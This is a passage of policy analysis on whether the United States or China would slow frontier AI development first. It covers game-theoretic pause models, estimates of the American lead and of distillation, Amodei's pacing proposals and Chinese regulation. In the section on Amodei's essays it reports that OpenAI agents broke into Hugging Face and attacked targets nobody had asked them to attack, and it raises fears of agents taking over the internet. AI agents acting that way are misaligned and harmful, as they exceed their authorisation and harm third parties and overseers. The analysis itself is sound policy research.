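P / (P + (1 − P)e^B).

With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5. At a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both race and 62% of the time if it pauses alone. But pausing alone also reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%, because a catastrophe then requires the follower both to win and to lose control. In RAND's model, a side that pauses alone gets no such benefit.

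A country pauses if C is high enough, and how high depends on what its rival is doing. That makes four thresholds, two for each country. Let p be a country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. It pauses against a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − p) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − p) − 1.

With s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these reduce to about 5.18(1 − p) − 1 and 19.73(1 − p) − 1, which give the following values.

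| The lowest C at which | Lead 0 | Lead 0.1 | Lead 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.59 | 0.39 | below 0 |
| the leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| the follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| the follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.86 | 13.42 | 16.38 |

At a lead of 0.2, both countries race if C is below 1.35, in a world called Preemption. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion). At a C of 2, for example, the leader's expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. The follower gets 0.21 by racing against the paused leader and 0.12 by pausing too. Above 3.56, both pause (Safe Harmony).

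At a lead of 0.1, both countries race if C is below 2.79. Between 2.79 and 4.31, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the countries are in the trust game, in the world called Trust. Above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower would still race if the leader did, but because the leader pauses, the follower pauses too.

These values of C are not extreme. At W = 1, defeat is worth 0, so a C of 1.35 means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.35 times the drop from victory to defeat. A government that thinks loss of control could kill everyone would probably put C much higher, though it might not if it regards defeat by its rival as the end of everything it values.

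In this example only the leader ever pauses alone. The follower would pause while the leader races only if C were at least 8.86, but once the follower has paused, the leader prefers to pause too at any C above 1.59.

The leader pauses alone only if its lead is also large, above about 0.134, which gives it at least a 79% chance of winning an even race. With σ at 0.2, a 64% chance of winning is enough, because racing then gives a smaller boost. W does not affect the minimum lead, but a smaller W lowers all the thresholds for C. For example, at W = 0.7 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses alone once C reaches about 0.65.

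### What the result depends on

The result depends most on the assumption that the race ends when one country wins, so that only the winner's carelessness matters. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing country could still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. Even a careful American victory would then protect nobody unless the United States could stop China from finishing. The less a careful victory protects, the more the game resembles RAND's, in which slowing alone makes nobody safer.

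They also treat each country as a single actor that chooses once, and mention American election cycles as one reason to doubt this. Competition among companies is another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that race for a commercial prize while each adds to a shared danger. If one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it achieves much less than a common rule would. In an illustrative scenario with assumed inputs, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If Gan is right about the incentives, the national pause that Roussel and colleagues describe would require a rule that binds all the leading American laboratories.

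*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption of a single choice and lets two firms set their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the best model is ahead of safety, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Under a strategy they call pacing, the follower always runs at full speed and only the leader waits, until either safety or the follower catches up. Once the two firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at the speed of safety. The leader therefore still slows first when the game has many moves, but it has to let the follower draw level, whereas Amodei wants to give up only part of the American lead.

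Whether a leader gains by slowing alone depends on the level of danger and on what the follower does after catching up. If the danger is low, lasting restraint is impossible. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing can both be stable. In one example at that level, a leader that waits for a rival who never slows earns about 1.5% less than if it races from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit), so it races. It does better by waiting if it expects the rival to slow once it catches up. At high levels of danger, a leader gains from a short pause even against a rival that always races.

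Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger, because a firm can build a lasting lead with hidden models before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safer when teams know less about each other. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can also use it to catch and punish cheating. Governments can change their policies at any time, so the newer result is probably the better guide to them.

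Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments put the same value on C, but whether the leader pauses while its rival races depends only on the leader's own C. The United States could therefore rationally pause alone even if Beijing did not share its fears. If the two values differ, China could also pause first. At a lead of 0.1, China would pause while the United States kept racing if China's C were above 13.42 and the United States' C were below 0.39, which means Beijing would have to fear loss of control more than thirty times as much as Washington does. At a lead of 0.2, the United States would respond to a Chinese pause by pausing too, at any positive C.

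Disagreement about whose laboratories are careless is a bigger problem for the prediction that fear alone would make the leader slow first. Suppose the leader still has an 88% chance of winning if it races and 62% if it pauses, but Washington believes that racing carries a 5% risk in American hands and a 30% risk in Chinese ones. By Washington's estimate, racing then leads to catastrophe about 8% of the time and pausing about 11% of the time. The more Washington feared catastrophe, the more it would want to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related "Saviour's Trap", which arises when the players hold different beliefs about safety or invest different amounts in it. Many American officials distrust China enough to make this a serious objection.

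A "pause" in the model of Roussel and colleagues is closer to pacing than to a halt. When both countries pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, and at a lead of 0.2 the leader does so 88% of the time. Beijing might well see a mutual pause as a safer route to American dominance. A real halt that froze both countries where they stood would suit the follower better and the leader worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a side likely to win may prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt if the danger is low enough. By the same reasoning, a leader with an 88% chance of winning and a 15% risk of disaster, for whom defeat is as bad as victory is good, would prefer to race unless disaster were more than about 4.3 times as bad as victory is good. Which country is more willing to slow therefore depends on whether the race would continue at a slower pace or stop.

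In these formulas, the leader's chance in an even race depends on the ratio of Δ to σ, not on its lead in months, so a lead of a given size helps less when nobody knows what building superintelligence will take. In practice, Washington would have to judge whether it would win about four times out of five if both countries raced, which it can't determine from a gap of several months on current benchmarks.

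We don't know how far either government is from the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order of the same year. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and Trump has since revoked the order. It shows growing concern among researchers and voters, but it is weak evidence about the value of C in the White House and no evidence about its value in Beijing. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion by a different argument, urging the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. The two papers share an author, Leonard Dung, so their agreement counts for less.

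*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. People did not play significantly more safely at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had expected them to. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to choose safety more often, and players who fell behind took more risks. This fits the idea that the leader is more likely to hold back. But the effect of being ahead was only just significant in one version of the analysis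 and not significant in another, and unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them.

### Is a close race more dangerous or less?

Roussel and colleagues write that an unavoidable race is most likely near parity, when each country is most tempted to cut corners. By contrast, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that risk-averse states should be readier to call off an AI race when they are close together. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a large chance of dying.

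They also answer the objection that an AI race has no fixed finish and that each step ahead may be worth more than the last. They reply that the first steps away from a tie are then worth the least, and that the rival can cancel them by spending more too. This reply is less convincing if the dominance doctrine is right and even a small lead keeps growing, because breaking the tie would then be very valuable.

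In Goldstein and Salib's footrace, running harms nobody. If running at full speed might kill both runners, the one with the nine-and-a-half-mile lead would have a good reason to walk. This is the situation in which the leader pauses alone in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Goldstein and Salib also assume that the runners can cancel the race together, but a government deciding whether to slow first has to act before it has any assurance that the other will slow too.

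The thresholds give some support to both sides, because parity makes a joint pause easier to keep but gives each country less reason to pause alone. At exact parity, a mutual pause is stable from a C of 1.59, which is lower than at a lead of 0.1 or 0.2. But a mutual race also remains stable up to a C of 8.86, much higher than at either lead, so neither country has a reason to stop first unless its fear is very great.

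The formulas do not quite match the paper's description of near-parity. The range of C in which racing is the only stable outcome is widest when the lead is about 0.134. It then extends up to 3.10, almost twice as high as at parity. With that lead, the leader is too close to its rival to pause alone, and the follower is too far behind to accept a mutual pause that would probably leave it second.

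## If one country slowed, what would the other's AI companies do?

If the United States slowed, Chinese AI companies would probably slow too, because part of their speed comes from American work. People who oppose an American slowdown usually assume that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed. How much the United States would lose by slowing depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work and how large the American lead is to begin with.

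### How far ahead is the United States?

The most widely used estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of capability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This is a backward-looking gap, meaning the time since American models first scored what the best Chinese ones score now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to reach today's American level. If Chinese progress slows, the forward-looking gap will be longer than the backward-looking one.

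Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the American lead over China in AI performance at only 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes this as a collapse from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. According to War on the Rocks, the 2.7% comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard whose users may not notice a difference that matters in research or programming. The gap on the same leaderboard was 1.7% in February 2025, so by this measure the American lead had grown slightly by the 2026 report.

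Public tests probably overstate how capable Chinese models are. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The trend seemed to be reversing by late November, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag might grow to nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and to American models'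 reasoning.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for this, which makes the lead about nine months. That adjustment is the writer's personal estimate. Trump's claim of a year or more is higher than most of these figures, but the secret tests and the unreleased models together would bring the lead close to a year.

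### How much does China gain by following?

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to meet less wind. Distillation is one form of it. Chinese companies also read American research, hire people who have worked in American laboratories, and buy older datasets and practice environments, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest of these, and vendors often sell them for far less some months later. Stealing models or research secrets is another form of drafting.

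In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed, which depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown. ChinaTalk tried to answer that question in December 2026, using an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

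According to IFP, the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months.

IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent, since a fourfold increase is two doublings, which are worth 6.5 months. That leaves a fourfold American advantage, worth another 6.5 months, which is close to the seven months Epoch AI observes.

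The estimate assumes that more compute will keep improving capability at the historical rate and that both countries use compute about equally well. It also assumes that distillation helps frontier models about as much as it did in published experiments, and the evidence for this is thin. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1, its step-by-step reasoning model. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

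Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that such results are hard to turn into a general figure. In the R1 experiments, distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on a difficult science test, but a hundred times or more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that it saves several times the compute across a broad range of tasks, which is compatible with IFP's factor of four but does little to confirm it.

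Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates a similar proportion. The Hindustan Times article puts China's lag at three to six months and quotes his estimate that it could almost double without distillation. How compute converts into months is less certain. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At the upper end of that range, a sixteenfold advantage would mean a lead of more than two years, and China would be gaining much more from drafting, or from its own ingenuity, than IFP thinks.

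ChinaTalk suspects that following the United States saves China a bit more than 6.5 months overall, because IFP's 6.5-month figure covers only distillation. It concludes that China's released models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if China could not follow the United States.

### What would an American slowdown cost?

Suppose drafting always closes half the gap between the level Chinese companies would reach alone and the American level. This matches IFP's estimate for the present, though nobody knows whether it would hold during a slowdown. Suppose also that Chinese companies working alone would improve as fast as American ones have, but 13 months later.

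If American progress stopped completely for six months, Chinese companies working alone would be seven months behind instead of 13, and drafting would halve that gap to three and a half months. If they instead continued at full speed from their present position, they would be half a month behind. With American progress stopped, the American lead in this example would last 13 months, or 6.5 if China did not slow. If American companies continued at half speed, the lead would last 26 months instead of 13.

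By the same reasoning, the United States can give up about 13 months of progress before China overtakes it, although its present lead is only half that long. A follower can get close to the leader by copying but cannot pass it that way, so China would have to make up the whole distance with its own work to take first place. The lead would still shrink every month, and fear of losing it would probably lead an American government to end the slowdown well before the lead was gone.

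A limit on compute works differently from a general reduction in speed. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold. An eightfold advantage amounts to a lead of 9.75 months without drafting. The lead is 4.9 months if drafting recovers half of that, and about 3.3 months if it still recovers 6.5 months. Either way, halving the compute would shorten the lead by less than half a year. Giving up three-quarters would leave a lead of between zero and 3.3 months. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under limits on inputs, but probably not all of it.

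These figures describe a single cut, after which American compute grows again as before. A fixed ceiling would shrink the American lead further each year. If Chinese companies doubled their compute every year while American companies stood still, the sixteenfold advantage would fall to eightfold after one year and fourfold after two. A ban on using AI to automate AI research has no obvious equivalent in compute, so the half-speed example is a rough but better guide to its effect.

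In ChinaTalk's other case, laboratories wait longer before releasing new models, testing them for safety while they keep building better ones. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories grow as fast as before. But Chinese companies have to wait longer for new models to learn from, and the effect of six extra months depends on how much progress those companies lose as a result. The table starts from a lead of seven months in released models, or nine months counting unreleased ones, and assumes that Chinese laboratories release their models at once.

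| Effect of a six-month longer wait | Lead in released models | Lead including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| No change (today) | 7 months | 9 months |
| China loses no progress | 1 month | 9 months |
| China loses 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| China loses 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

If drafting closes half the distance, as in the middle case, the public would see China catching up while the actual American lead grew. This could make the policy hard to defend in Washington, where people judge the race mostly by released models. American companies would also lose some sales, though ChinaTalk argues that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

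An American slowdown would affect some Chinese companies more than others. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects to the idea that the whole country distils, because Anthropic's February report accused only three laboratories. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The reported reasons were fear of the White House and concern that copying Claude, Anthropic's model, might keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original. If American companies slowed, more Chinese companies might follow ByteDance and put their compute into original research, since they would have less to copy and be closer to first place.

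The other country's AI companies would have little reason to slow down voluntarily. The smaller Chinese laboratories are unprofitable and need new models to raise money, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

### What could make the lead shrink faster?

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, Chinese companies will depend less on American progress, so they will lose less if America slows.

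They would start from further behind, though. In the example above, the American lead lasts 13 months during a complete stop whether or not distillation continues, because China has to close the whole gap itself. The lead would be shorter if Chinese companies kept the benefit of what they have already copied. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, warns that each generation of American models they distil lets them "lock in gains". If they could continue at full speed without any more help, they would catch up after 6.5 months of a complete American stop. That seems unlikely, because the copied gains would have to work like a permanent fourfold increase in chips, but some of the benefit would probably last.

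Blocking distillation completely is hard. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

Programming is the hardest area to protect. A coding agent edits files and runs tests, often on the customer's computer, so the customer can see each action even if the model's reasoning is hidden. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions and use the tests to check whether the code works. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, and concentrated on agentic coding. Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering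 and other long tasks. These skills matter most for automating AI research and for hacking, so China would keep its best source of help in the areas where an American slowdown is supposed to reduce the danger.

Another possibility is that Chinese companies have found better methods and need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's similar model, o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect laboratories with little compute to innovate faster, because those with more can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research cited by Qian.

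This answer is good as long as American laboratories keep experimenting freely, but a limit on research compute would remove part of the advantage it relies on.

China's supply of chips could also change during a slowdown. IFP estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint. Losing both would cut their compute almost in half and set them back by nearly three months, at IFP's conversion rate. But an American limit on compute could increase China's supply if Washington did not enforce its export controls. 80,000 Hours argues that American companies, which are short of chips, use the ones kept from China. If Washington stopped American laboratories from using more chips, that shortage would ease, and chip makers and foreign data centres would look for other customers.

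All these estimates assume steady progress, which is their most serious weakness. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research, which could widen the American lead even if the ratio of compute stays the same. An American rule against automated research would give up that advantage. Chinese companies could still automate theirs, and MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If automated research makes each month's progress much greater than the last, a Chinese company that reached that stage while American ones waited could overtake them much sooner than 13 months of ordinary progress would suggest.

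### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's proposals are the best-known attempt to base a policy on the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

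The September plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order. In the first, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Until the third step succeeds, companies in democratic countries can slow only as much as the American lead allows, which is why Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips.

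He also says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of seven to nine months is too short for that if China keeps its present speed. If China loses half its help as America slows, as in the example above, the 13 months would just about cover a one-year delay but not a two-year one. So the policy depends on drafting being a large part of China's progress, or on controls strict enough to lengthen the lead.

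In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also backs three bills on chip controls, which thezvi lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

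The speed limit, the most concrete part, would make a company that builds a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a limit that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The group estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Both delays are shorter than the average American lead of seven months, but the second could exceed the lowest estimates of that lead, which are three or four months.

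One gap in the proposal is that the waiting period covers a company's research but not its sales. If Anthropic released a model on the first day of the waiting period, a Chinese laboratory that got access to it could use it for AI research before Anthropic was allowed to. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to delay the release too, or get much better at keeping such customers out.

Lifland mainly objects that the lead is far too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that fear of China is a weaker objection even to a full pause. They disagree partly about China and partly about how much time safety research needs, and the compute-based estimates help only with the first question.

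### If China slowed instead

American labs depend much less on Chinese work than Chinese labs do on American work. Epoch AI notes that ideas flow in both directions, and that labs with plenty of compute can easily copy the methods that Chinese developers publish. DeepSeek, for example, has published techniques that make models cheaper to train and run. But ChinaTalk judges that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

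If China slowed, the leading American companies would therefore lose a few useful ideas but would probably carry on as before, because their closest competitors are each other. Tom's Hardware cites an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from nearly all the leading Western laboratories scored in between.

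Smaller Western companies would be affected more. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how they further train Chinese open-weight models for their own products. Many also choose Chinese models for their price. When Zhipu's GLM 5.2 came out in June, it cost less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5. If Chinese companies stopped releasing better models, some of these customers would have to go back to the expensive American ones, which would give the leading American laboratories more money for training.

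A Chinese slowdown would also weaken a common argument against American regulation. David Sacks used the release of Kimi K3 to argue that the United States should not slow its AI development with too many rules, according to NDTV. But Trump said he refused to slow down because he wanted to keep the American lead, and a larger lead might not change his mind.

With drafting, China would fall less far behind under some kinds of slowdown. Suppose Chinese companies cut their own efforts so that, working alone, they would improve at half speed for a year, while American companies carried on as before. Without drafting, their lag would grow from 6.5 months to 12.5. If drafting still made up half of the six months lost, the lag would grow only to 9.5. Beijing could therefore restrict spending or computing power and still benefit partly from American progress, as long as Chinese companies could copy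 American models. A limit on capability itself would set China back more, because its companies would have to give up the abilities they could copy as well as those they could develop themselves.

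## When has China curbed its own technology companies?

Since 2020 the Chinese government has stopped a large share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba billions of dollars, devastated the private tutoring business and kept advanced chips from laboratories that wanted to buy them. It can clearly slow its AI companies, and it will hurt its own companies when it has a reason. But it has not yet limited how capable a model AI companies may train. Nearly all its AI rules concern what models may generate, who may use them and where they may go.

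### How Beijing can act

The Communist Party sets the direction, often in very general terms, and ministries and local governments decide how to carry it out. A remark by Xi can be enough to make them act. According to Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, regulators moved swiftly against private tutoring after he called it a "social problem". Other instructions take longer to show results. In July 2024 a five-yearly meeting of senior party officials called for a system to supervise AI safety, but the Carnegie Endowment saw no clear sign of a government-connected safety institution for months afterwards.

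The CAC's main tool is registration. Since March 2022, its rules have required companies to file their recommendation algorithms with the agency, which later adapted the system for generative AI. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, so registration does not seem to have slowed the industry much. CAC teams also audit the models, mainly on how they answer politically sensitive questions. Because registration is compulsory, the agency can keep a product from the Chinese public by not approving it.

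Penalties start with warnings and can escalate to fines or suspension of the service. Much of the rules' wording is vague. For example, the algorithm rules require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", a requirement the Carnegie Endowment considers too vague to enforce. The Asia Society paper, discussing similar rules on deepfakes, points out that regulators can decide which companies have broken them and when. Both may be right, since officials who can't apply a rule consistently can still use it against a company that has displeased them.

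Officials can also restrict companies without publishing rules. In September 2025 the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed to comply with American export controls, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. The decision was not public, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) relied on people familiar with it. Such an instruction can take effect immediately, and companies have no published order to challenge.

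The Asia Society paper argues that the Chinese government can regulate AI "more swiftly and secretly" because it does not have to compromise. Ministries issue most AI rules without a vote in the legislature. The CAC took three months to finalize its draft rules on generative AI. In October 2026, two ministries announced a registration system for AI technology exports that took effect the same day.

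Chinese ministries still compete for control of AI policy and have to make some compromises. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, gained influence after 2022 and has promoted assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. China has been discussing a comprehensive AI law since the early 2020s but still has not passed one. Beijing acts quickly when its top leaders agree on a specific target, but without that agreement it can be as slow as any other government.

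### From light rules to the crackdown

The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. The first began with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and lasted until early 2020. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge, local governments competed to attract AI companies with subsidies, and the CAC had only a marginal role. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. The government made few rules, partly because the technology was new and partly because Chinese leaders believed they had to catch up.

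The crackdown began in November 2020, when regulators suspended the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, just before it was due. The Asia Society paper calls this apparent revenge for a talk in which Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, went beyond acceptable criticism. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and in July they began a cybersecurity investigation of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in the United States. The government also cracked down on for-profit tutoring and banned bitcoin mining. State entities acquired board seats at some technology companies.

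The cost of these measures is hard to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment cites tutoring as one of the industries worth tens of billions of dollars that the government was ready to decimate. The effect on technology investment as a whole is harder to isolate, because pandemic lockdowns, a property crisis and American chip controls hit the economy at around the same time. Economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022.

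The crackdown showed that Beijing will accept large losses, which supports the case that China would slow first, but its motives were mostly political. Xi wanted to reduce inequality and stop rich businessmen from becoming a rival centre of power, and the party wanted firm control before its hundredth anniversary in 2021. None of the main cases arose because officials thought a technology was too powerful, so the crackdown does not show that Beijing would want slower progress in AI. Some in the party even expected strict regulation to help innovation by directing it towards strategically valuable uses.

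The AI rules of the period fit this pattern and did not limit what models a company could train. The algorithm rules led platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The deepfake rules, which took effect in January 2023, required AI-generated content to be labelled and users to give their real names.

The crackdown may explain why China lagged when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, since the timing fits. Another good explanation is that the leaders of Chinese companies and the government thought of AI mainly as a set of applications like facial recognition. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, but that kind of AI turned out to matter less.

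### How the generative AI rules became softer

In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation that would have required developers of generative AI to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and all their models' output. No developer could have met that standard, because the text that language models learn from contains mistakes, opinions and fiction, and the models sometimes invent things. The CAC's own standards committee now accepts that a system based on statistics can't be completely reliable. If officials had enforced the draft literally, it would have stopped Chinese companies from offering large language models, and China would have unintentionally slowed its AI industry before the United States did.

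Chinese scholars held roundtables on the draft and published specific changes that would soften it. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month earlier, and other large companies lobbied quietly. The Carnegie Endowment calls the resistance unprecedented for China's AI policy community. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC signed it second of seven agencies, after the CAC, and in China the signing order indicates influence.

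The requirements were still burdensome, but companies could now work out how to meet them using detailed technical documents from TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC. As the word "services" in the title indicates, the measures cover what companies offer to users, so a laboratory can keep training models while it waits for approval.

This episode is evidence that Beijing cannot always easily impose the restrictions it wants on AI. Tutoring companies had no such success in 2021, but by 2023 the leadership was worried about both the economy and the gap with the United States, so it was ready to listen. The same companies and scholars would probably lobby the CAC against a proposal to limit training, and the NDRC would likely support them as long as the economy needed AI.

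### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

The Carnegie Endowment hypothesizes that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. It also proposes that sound economic growth allows Beijing to tighten, while a slump pushes it to loosen. The table shows the history behind this hypothesis.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy |
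|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low, catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Light rules, heavy investment |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, ahead in facial recognition | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules, AI law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak in mid-2025 | Mixed |

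According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's economy and its confidence in its technology moved together until 2025, so nobody could tell which had more influence on regulation. But Carnegie's own figures suggest otherwise, since growth was healthy in the first period and the rules still stayed light, presumably because China felt behind. If confidence matters more than growth, one would expect Beijing to have been tightening the rules since DeepSeek-R1 appeared, even with a weak economy.

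China has been tightening, on the whole, though four periods are a very small sample and the hypothesis comes from the same history it explains. The hypothesis also predicts little when confidence is high and the economy is weak, since almost any policy would fit. Confidence is also hard to measure. In January 2026, leading Chinese executives were gloomy about catching up. By October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described significant progress over the summer, and the ministries had just proposed China's broadest controls on AI technology so far.

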